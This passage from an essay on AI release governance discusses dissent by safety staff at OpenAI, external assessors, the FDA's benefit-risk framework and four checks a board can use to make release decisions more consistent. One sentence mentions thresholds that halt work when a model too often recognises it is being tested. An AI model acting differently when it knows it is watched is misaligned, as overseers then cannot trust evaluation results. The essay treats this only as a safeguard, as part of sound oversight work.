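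Employees also have to feel safe enough to write a dissent. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but employees who believe their former colleagues may write milder dissents either way.

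Apollo's assessors do not depend on OpenAI for their careers, but the company controls some of what they can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned only from talking to employees if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that the company declined.

### How the FDA compares benefits and risks

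The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar decision whenever a company wants to sell a new drug. The drug may help many patients and badly harm a few, and the agency has to decide before anyone knows all the drug's effects. The company submits the evidence, but the agency's reviewers write the assessment, which makes it less likely to promote the drug.

In 2012 Congress required the FDA to use a structured framework for these decisions, partly to achieve "a consistent and systematic approach". Reviewers answer the same four groups of questions for every new drug. An AI developer could ask close equivalents:

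| FDA heading | What reviewers ask about a drug | What a board could ask about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How serious is the disease? | What problem would the model help to solve? |
| Current treatment options | How well do existing treatments work? | What can people already do with other models? |
| Benefit | What did the trials show? | What have vetted users achieved with it? |
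| Risk and risk management | What harm could the drug do, and how can doctors limit it? | What harm could the model do, and how well do the safeguards limit it? |

For each heading, reviewers write the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. If two reviewers reach opposite conclusions, a reader can see whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much the facts matter. The FDA decided not to base the framework on numerical scores because it thought the weights would be debatable and could hide the judgements behind them. It still allows quantitative analysis where that helps.

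It is unclear whether the framework has made the FDA's decisions more consistent, because no published study appears to compare how often reviewers treated similar drugs alike before and after its introduction. The nearest evidence is a study by Mwango Kashoki and colleagues (2020), which found that the FDA and its European counterpart eventually agreed on 98% of 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. But the two agencies structure their assessments differently, so their agreement probably owes more to shared trial data and similar standards than to any particular table. AI developers have no comparable trials, and using the same table would not make up for that.

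The framework also didn't prevent one of the agency's most disputed decisions. In 2020, ten of eleven outside advisers said the evidence did not show that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved it the next year because it reduced a protein in the brain that might be linked to the disease. Outsiders can see from the published reviews that the agency had changed its grounds for approval and which of its staff had objected. No comparable record is public for OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

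### Four cheap checks

A board can test its own consistency without adopting any of these procedures. It could try the following checks on its next release, mostly with papers that staff have to write anyway. No AI developer appears to have published a test of any of these checks on its own release decisions, so the evidence comes from other fields.

To check whether framing affects directors' votes, staff can write the release paper in two versions that describe the same facts differently. Some directors read one version, the rest read the other, and all of them vote privately before the meeting. A single result proves little, because a board is far smaller than the groups of hundreds used in framing experiments. If a board of seven were split into groups of three and four, and each director were equally likely to vote either way, the groups would differ by at least 50 percentage points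 about 22% of the time. A gap still gives the directors a reason to exchange papers and discuss what they noticed, and a company could combine the results of many decisions. A simpler remedy is to have directors list the advantages and disadvantages of each option before voting, which has some support from a small experiment. Shaneen Almashat and colleagues (2008) asked students to do this before choosing between medical treatments, and the wording then no longer affected their choices.

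The board can also compare the new model's file with that of a model it has already judged. Christopher Hsee's dictionary experiment and a simulated hiring task both provide evidence for this approach. In the hiring task, Iris Bohnet and colleagues (2016) found that people who assessed one candidate at a time were influenced by gender stereotypes, while people who compared two candidates mostly chose by past performance. For a release, the most informative comparison is probably with a model on which the board made the opposite decision to the one it is now considering, because the directors would have to name the difference that justifies treating the two models differently.

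Before the test results arrive, each director can write down which result would make them vote for a hold. Developers already do this in a general way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that their policies contain conditions for halting development and deployment, and OpenAI recommends thresholds that block further work if a model too often recognises that it is being tested. A condition for a single release can be more exact, such as "more than three successful attacks in 1,000 attempts". Medical research offers some evidence that such commitments matter. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US heart institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did, though other things changed over those years too. A board can still ignore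 a written condition when a launch is at stake, but there will be a record that the condition existed.

Finally, the board can keep a log of the options it considered, the evidence it had, its reasons and any objections. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on people who had to justify their decisions. People thought more carefully if they learned of this requirement before making up their minds and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. If they learned of it afterwards, they mostly defended what they had already decided. Directors should therefore write down their reasons before they vote.

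Staff can also use the log for a stricter test, by removing the model's name and the decision from an old file and giving it to several qualified people who were not involved. Kahneman and his colleagues ran a similar test at an insurance company, where underwriters independently set premiums for the same customers. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.
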